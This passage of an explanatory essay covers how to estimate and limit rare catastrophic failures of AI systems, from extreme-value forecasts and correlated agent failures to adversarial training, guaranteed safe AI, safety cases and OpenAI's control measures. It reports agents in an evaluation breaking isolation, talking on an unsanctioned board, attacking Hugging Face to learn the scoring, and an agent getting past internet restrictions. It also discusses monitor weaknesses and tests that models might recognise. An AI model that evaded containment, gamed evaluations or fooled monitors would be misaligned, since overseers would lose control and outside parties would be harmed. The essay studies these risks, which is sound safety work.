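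They relied on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Suppose $q$ is the probability that a request produces the harmful answer. They convert it to a score,

$$s = -\ln(-\ln q)$$

which rises with $q$. Among the riskiest requests, the share with a score above $s$ falls roughly as $e^{a-bs}$, so its logarithm forms a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the highest scores in the test and extend it. If the riskiest of $m$ test requests has probability $q_m$, the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ requests in use is

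$$\ln q_n = \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/b}\ln q_m$$

Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and that $b$ is 4. The worst of a million requests would then have about a 9% chance. A small test that looks safe can therefore imply a serious risk at scale. But the forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line, falling to 3% if $b$ is 5 and rising to 25% if $b$ is 3.

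Jones and colleagues made forecasts from one set of requests, then checked them against up to a thousand times as many. For the riskiest single request, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but not to show that a system meets a limit like those for aircraft. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so its forecasts don't account for new kinds of requests or for people who search for the worst one.

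An earlier paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), compared two other approaches on very small language models. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular unlikely next word. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about as much computation as 65,536 ordinary runs. Simply counting how often the word appears is almost useless with so few runs. If the true probability were one in a million, counting would give an estimate of zero 94% of the time and one at least 15 times too high the rest of the time.

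The more successful approach was importance sampling, which deliberately tests inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the tester makes the dangerous inputs 10,000 times as common as they are in use, and sees 100 failures in 10,000 tests. Each failure counts for only one ten-thousandth, so the estimate is

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000} = \text{one in a million}$$

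In the first approach, a tester who overlooks one kind of dangerous input will usually underestimate the probability. The other approach recorded the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to them and extended its tail. It was less accurate than the first but still better than counting. Both approaches need an exact description of the input distribution. Wu and Hilton had one because they had specified the distribution themselves, but nobody has one for an agent that browses the web and deals with customers.

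### When many copies fail together

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and the average number of failures does not show whether they will come one at a time or all together. If $n$ copies each fail with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the number of failures has an average of $np$ and a variance of

$$np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

If 1,200 copies of an agent each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of 12 will fail per day. If the failures are independent, the typical deviation from that average is about 3, and more than 30 failures in one day would be extremely unlikely. If the correlation between failures is 0.1, the typical deviation rises to 38. Most days would then have fewer failures than average, and a few would have far more.

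Hundreds of real agents have failed together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated. It also reported that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

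The total of 700 does not by itself prove that the agents influenced each other. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 58% chance of joining, we would expect about 700 to join. But the agents were in contact, so we can't treat their decisions as independent. Their similar training and the evaluation they all faced could also have led many of them to the same decision, even without a message board. The total does not show how much each cause contributed. About 500 agents did not join, so similar training and contact did not make them all act alike.

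For a tester, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Even at a correlation of 0.1, results from 1,200 agents would carry about as much information as ten independent results, by the same formula as for repeated runs. A million runs without an incident under one set of conditions may therefore be weak evidence of how the agents will behave when conditions change for all of them at once.

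Shared failures also make a second opinion less useful. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and copies of one model have much more in common than those programs did. Taking a majority vote among several runs of GPT-5 would not help with any of the tasks it always failed. Using one model to check another has a similar limit. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its answers wrong and a checker generally misses 10% of wrong answers. If the checker also misses 10% of this agent's mistakes, 0.5% of all answers will be wrong and undetected. If it misses 60% of them because both models find the same things difficult, the figure is 3%. A company can learn the checker's miss rate for its agent only by testing the checker on errors the agent actually makes.

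## Should an irreversible failure be weighed in an average or ruled out?

Some errors are too destructive to collect for testing. Wiener's extreme example was nuclear war. In his 1960 article, he thought it quite likely that machines would learn when to launch missiles, much as Samuel's program had learned checkers. Samuel's program could play one game after another, but humanity would probably not survive enough nuclear wars to train a machine. Weapons would also change so much over that time that the first wars would no longer be a useful guide.

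Such a machine would therefore have to learn from war games, and someone would have to decide what counts as winning. Wiener warned that if the rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that it would pursue victory even if this meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival.

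Wiener's statistical criterion needs an input distribution and a loss for each outcome. For nuclear war, we have no past record from which to estimate the distribution, and the scoring rules of a war game are only a guess at the loss. Wiener advised being quite sure that a machine's purpose is the one we really want when its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can step in. He did not say how much risk to accept if we can't be sure.

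### Putting a price on disaster

One answer is that an average handles disasters well if the designer assigns them a large enough loss. Expected-utility theory supports this view. In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices under risk meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising average utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. For a terrible outcome, that number can be as low as the person likes.

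Suppose each use of a machine brings a benefit of 1 and has a probability $p$ of a disaster that costs $D$. The machine is worth using if

$$pD < 1$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $D$ is 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1 per use and the machine is worth having. If $D$ is 10 million, the expected loss is 10 and the machine should stay off.

A rule against any chance of disaster would forbid nearly every useful machine, including cars, aircraft and ventilators. It would often forbid going without them too, because patients also die without ventilators. A milder rule would always prefer the option with the lower chance of disaster and consider benefits only to break ties. But exact ties almost never occur, so a one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance of disaster would outweigh any benefit. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, continuity, excludes this rule. It requires that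 someone who prefers A to B and B to C accept some small enough chance of C to get A instead of B. Most people accept small risks even to their own lives, for example when they drive across town for a better dinner.

Assigning an infinite loss to an irreversible failure doesn't help, because every option with any chance of that failure then has an infinite expected loss. A machine that fails this way once in a billion uses would rank no higher than one that fails every other time.

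### Losses that end everything

The right loss is easy to underestimate when a failure also destroys whatever would have come afterwards. Suppose each use brings a benefit of 1, but with probability $p$ it brings nothing and ends all future uses. Let $V$ be the expected total benefit. With probability $1-p$ we gain 1 and are back where we started, so

$$V = (1-p)(1+V), \qquad V = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

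$V$ is 999 if $p$ is one in 1,000, and 9,999 if $p$ is one in 10,000. The safer machine is worth ten times as much in the long run, although the expected benefit of its next use is less than 0.1% higher.

Delay can therefore be worth a great deal. Suppose a new system would have a 1% chance of ending everything if launched now, and a 0.5% chance after another year of research. Waiting gives up a year of the system's benefits but reduces the chance of losing the future by half a percentage point, so it is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 200 years of those benefits.

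An average can also be high when nearly every individual outcome is bad. Suppose gamblers repeatedly stake all their money on a bet that doubles it 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. Each bet raises their average wealth by 20%, so after 20 bets the average is 38 times the starting sum. But only about one in 27,000 still has any money, and that one has about a million times the starting sum.

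The usual reply is that these gamblers averaged the wrong quantity. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the value of wealth by its logarithm. A gambler who stakes a fraction $f$ on each bet and follows Bernoulli's proposal would maximise

$$0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

The maximum is at $f = 0.2$, so this gambler stakes a fifth of the money each time and never loses all of it. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the gambler would refuse any bet with any chance of losing everything, however good the odds. Maximizing an average can therefore rule out a disaster completely if the utility falls steeply enough, and people who disagree about whether to weigh disasters or rule them out may actually disagree about the utility function.

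### Disasters missing from the record

Someone willing to assign a finite loss to disaster still needs to know how likely it is. The machine with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million has an expected loss of 10 per use, but a tester who runs it 100,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster and recording an average loss of zero. A tail average calculated from the same record would miss the disaster too.

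By the $3/p$ rule, 100,000 uses without a disaster still allow a failure probability of up to 3 in 100,000. The expected loss could then be anything from nothing to 300 per use, for a benefit of 1. In general, to show by testing that the expected loss is below a benefit of $b$, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{3D}{b}$$

uses without a disaster, or 30 million here. The worse the disaster, the longer the test has to be, and if the disaster is irreversible, nobody can start the test again after a failure.

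Without such a test, the decision depends on someone's judgement of $p$. If one expert says one in a million and another says one in a billion, their expected losses differ by a factor of 1,000, and the calculation doesn't settle their disagreement. Ruling failures out also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which failures are possible.

Small risks also add up. At one failure per million uses, a billion uses produce about 1,000 failures. If a single failure would be irreversible, the chance of having any matters most. Over a billion uses, even a failure probability of one in a billion gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance below 1%, the probability per use must be below about one in 100 billion. A constant annual risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over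 all years never exceeds 2%.

### A limit in place of a price

Limits on failure probability, like those for aircraft, are a compromise. The designer maximises average performance subject to

$$P(\text{disaster}) \le \alpha$$

The regulator chooses $\alpha$ and doesn't have to put a figure on the loss from a disaster. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller version, a societal risk curve, which sets how often per year a society will accept harmful events of each size.

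A limit on the probability of disaster still implies a weight for disasters relative to benefits. Suppose that relaxing the limit from one disaster in a million uses to two in a million would bring an extra benefit of 10 per use. A regulator who refuses is treating a disaster as at least 10 million times as important as a benefit of 1. A limit is useful because people can agree on it without agreeing on the weight, and can apply it to every machine of the same kind.

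In September 2026 a similar dispute arose over AI training, after an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions. The security researcher Sean Heelan argued that a company should train agents only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, replied that some expected damage is acceptable if OpenAI can easily pay for it and does. He thought that unbounded damage, such as wrecking the internet, could be very different. Payment makes the company count other people's losses in its own average, but only when a loss leaves someone able to pay and someone to receive the money.

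### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, used a related distinction in 2021 to divide up the problem of alignment, which is to make AI systems do what people intend. He called a situation low-stakes if a few decisions never matter much on their own, so that people care only about average behaviour over a long period. Developers can then keep retraining the system on new data. When the inputs change, it may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the harm becomes serious. The main remaining task is to find the right training objective.

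Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Christiano's goal for $T$ decisions is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always does as intended, to the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

This resembles the guarantee for the gunner who learns by weights. If $\rho$ and $k$ are both 1, the shortfall over a million decisions is on the order of 1,000, or 0.1% of the largest possible loss. If retraining takes 100 decisions to have an effect, the shortfall rises to 10%. If a single decision can cause a loss of a million, the formula allows a total loss of a billion, and an average over ordinary decisions gives no reassurance about a loss of that size.

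Christiano noted that the proof covers only convex losses, not neural networks, though he expected networks to behave similarly. He also warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety. A situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand, and retraining can't correct an error that nobody recognises.

Designers can sometimes reduce the harm a failure does. If an agent's deletions go into a bin for 30 days, a wrong deletion becomes an inconvenience instead of a permanent loss. Restricting who uses a new system has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve monitoring, then restored limited access.

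This approach works only if people survive the failures. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* compares the developers of superintelligent AI to someone building the first steam-powered vehicle, who has never heard of brakes and will die if the design is wrong. Developers might fix every problem in a system not quite powerful enough to kill everyone, then make one fatal omission in the next. The danger depends largely on whether weaker systems fail in all the ways that stronger ones will. OpenAI's experience supports both sides, because the company repaired the failures it found, but its tests had not revealed them in advance.

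### Half an hour to find a failure

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit Redwood Research, tested how close training can come to eliminating a particular failure. A small language model continued pieces of fan fiction, and the researchers treated any continuation in which a character was injured as if it were a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that a continuation contained an injury and rejected it if the estimate was above a very low threshold. This strictness did not noticeably lower the quality of the stories.

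The researchers then hired people to write stories containing injuries that the classifier would miss. Some used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements. The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and retrained the classifier.

| Measure | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in continuations of ordinary stories | about 0.003% | no measurable change |
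| Average time to find a failure, unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The classifier cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, making injuries roughly 800 times rarer. By the statistical criterion this is an excellent result. But a billion continuations would still include about 30,000 with injuries, and a person with the right tool could find one in under half an hour. The classifier gave a 0.1% chance of violence to one example in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, in which a brick hits a man in the face and kills him before the sentence turns into a garbled advertisement for video games.

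Training on attacks doubled the time a known kind of attack took, which is useful against an attacker with limited patience, but it did not show that failures had become rare enough to ignore. The task was also easier than a real high-stakes one because the injuries were imaginary, so the researchers could collect as many as they liked without harming anyone.

### Proving a limit on harm

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, since testers may miss a failure that an attacker finds and a deceptive system may recognise the test. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A DNA-synthesis machine, one of their examples, shows what each would do:

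| Component | Purpose | In a DNA-synthesis machine |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | How genetic sequences relate to disease |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The risk of harm from a sequence stays below a stated limit |
| Verifier | Checks the AI or its output against the other two | Approves or rejects each requested sequence |

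The AI can remain a black box, as long as nothing it produces takes effect without the verifier's approval. This guarantee covers the output's effects in the world, whereas proofs about neural networks usually limit how the output responds to changes in the input. A proven upper limit on the probability of harm would also qualify as a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component. For the verifier, the scale runs from no quantitative guarantee at level 0 to a proof short enough for people to read and check at level 10. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possibilities it has not covered.

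They also show how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system with a proof of safety over $n$ steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and one step per second, this falls to 37% in less than 12 days. Keeping it above 99% for a year requires an $\epsilon$ below about one in 3 billion. The formula gives only a lower limit, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

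### Is there a model to prove things about?

Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and critics doubt that anyone can describe the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

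Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even with a proof of this kind, somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

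*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already includes the reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be so, but the AI only has to predict the results of its own plan, while a guarantee has to cover every harmful plan, using a model that people can trust.

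A better reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof based on it holds whatever the exact temperature is. Such a model doesn't need complete data about starting conditions either. When people's behaviour is unpredictable, the model can allow for everything they might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case.

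A guarantee becomes useless if the model behind it allows for too many possibilities. Suppose a car at 30 miles an hour needs about three seconds to stop, and the model allows for pedestrians running in any direction at 3 metres a second. To guarantee that it will hit nobody, the car has to slow down whenever someone is within about 9 metres of its path, which on a city street is most of the time.

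The same reply proposes checking the model while the system runs. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then needs to show only that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the system will be safe for years. This works for a machine whose mistakes develop slowly enough to observe, but it helps less with a chatbot's advice, which may do harm months later and somewhere else.

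The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list doesn't require simulating the human body, but the proof offers no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

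Progress has been clearest on proofs about software. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* tested whether language models can write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in the programming language Dafny and 27% of those in Lean. On an older Dafny test, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These gains make verification easier, but the specifications in such tests describe what a program should compute, which is far easier to state than what harms a person.

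### Arguing from mixed evidence

Most developers who want more than test scores have turned to safety cases, the structured arguments that Waymo also uses. A safety case can combine proofs, tests, monitoring and expert judgement, so it doesn't need a complete model of the world. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers of the most capable models to explain why their systems are safe enough, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about using them for the most advanced AI is only beginning.

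Mixed evidence makes it hard to support a very small probability, because the argument itself may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about risks with low probabilities and high stakes:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Lowering the one-in-a-million estimate tenfold would hardly change the overall risk, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it. The same calculation applies to a formal proof whose world model may be wrong.

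Companies have begun to make safety cases a condition of training or deploying AI models. In 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews from public releases to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power.

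IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior people review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure that the model will behave as intended. Alignment and other controls become more important as the model gains wider access.

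Mowshowitz welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, that they list risks one by one and so miss any that nobody has thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This makes statistical sense because attempts are more common than disasters, and people can learn from them without suffering the harm.

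*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs AI agents. A central service called Control Room checks that each job still has permission to use a model, and if the service breaks down, every request fails. OpenAI thus accepts frequent small losses of working time to avoid the rare case in which an agent runs without supervision. The model may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after a decision to stop a job. That may be quick enough if someone notices the problem in time, but Wiener warned that when a machine is faster than its operators, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late.
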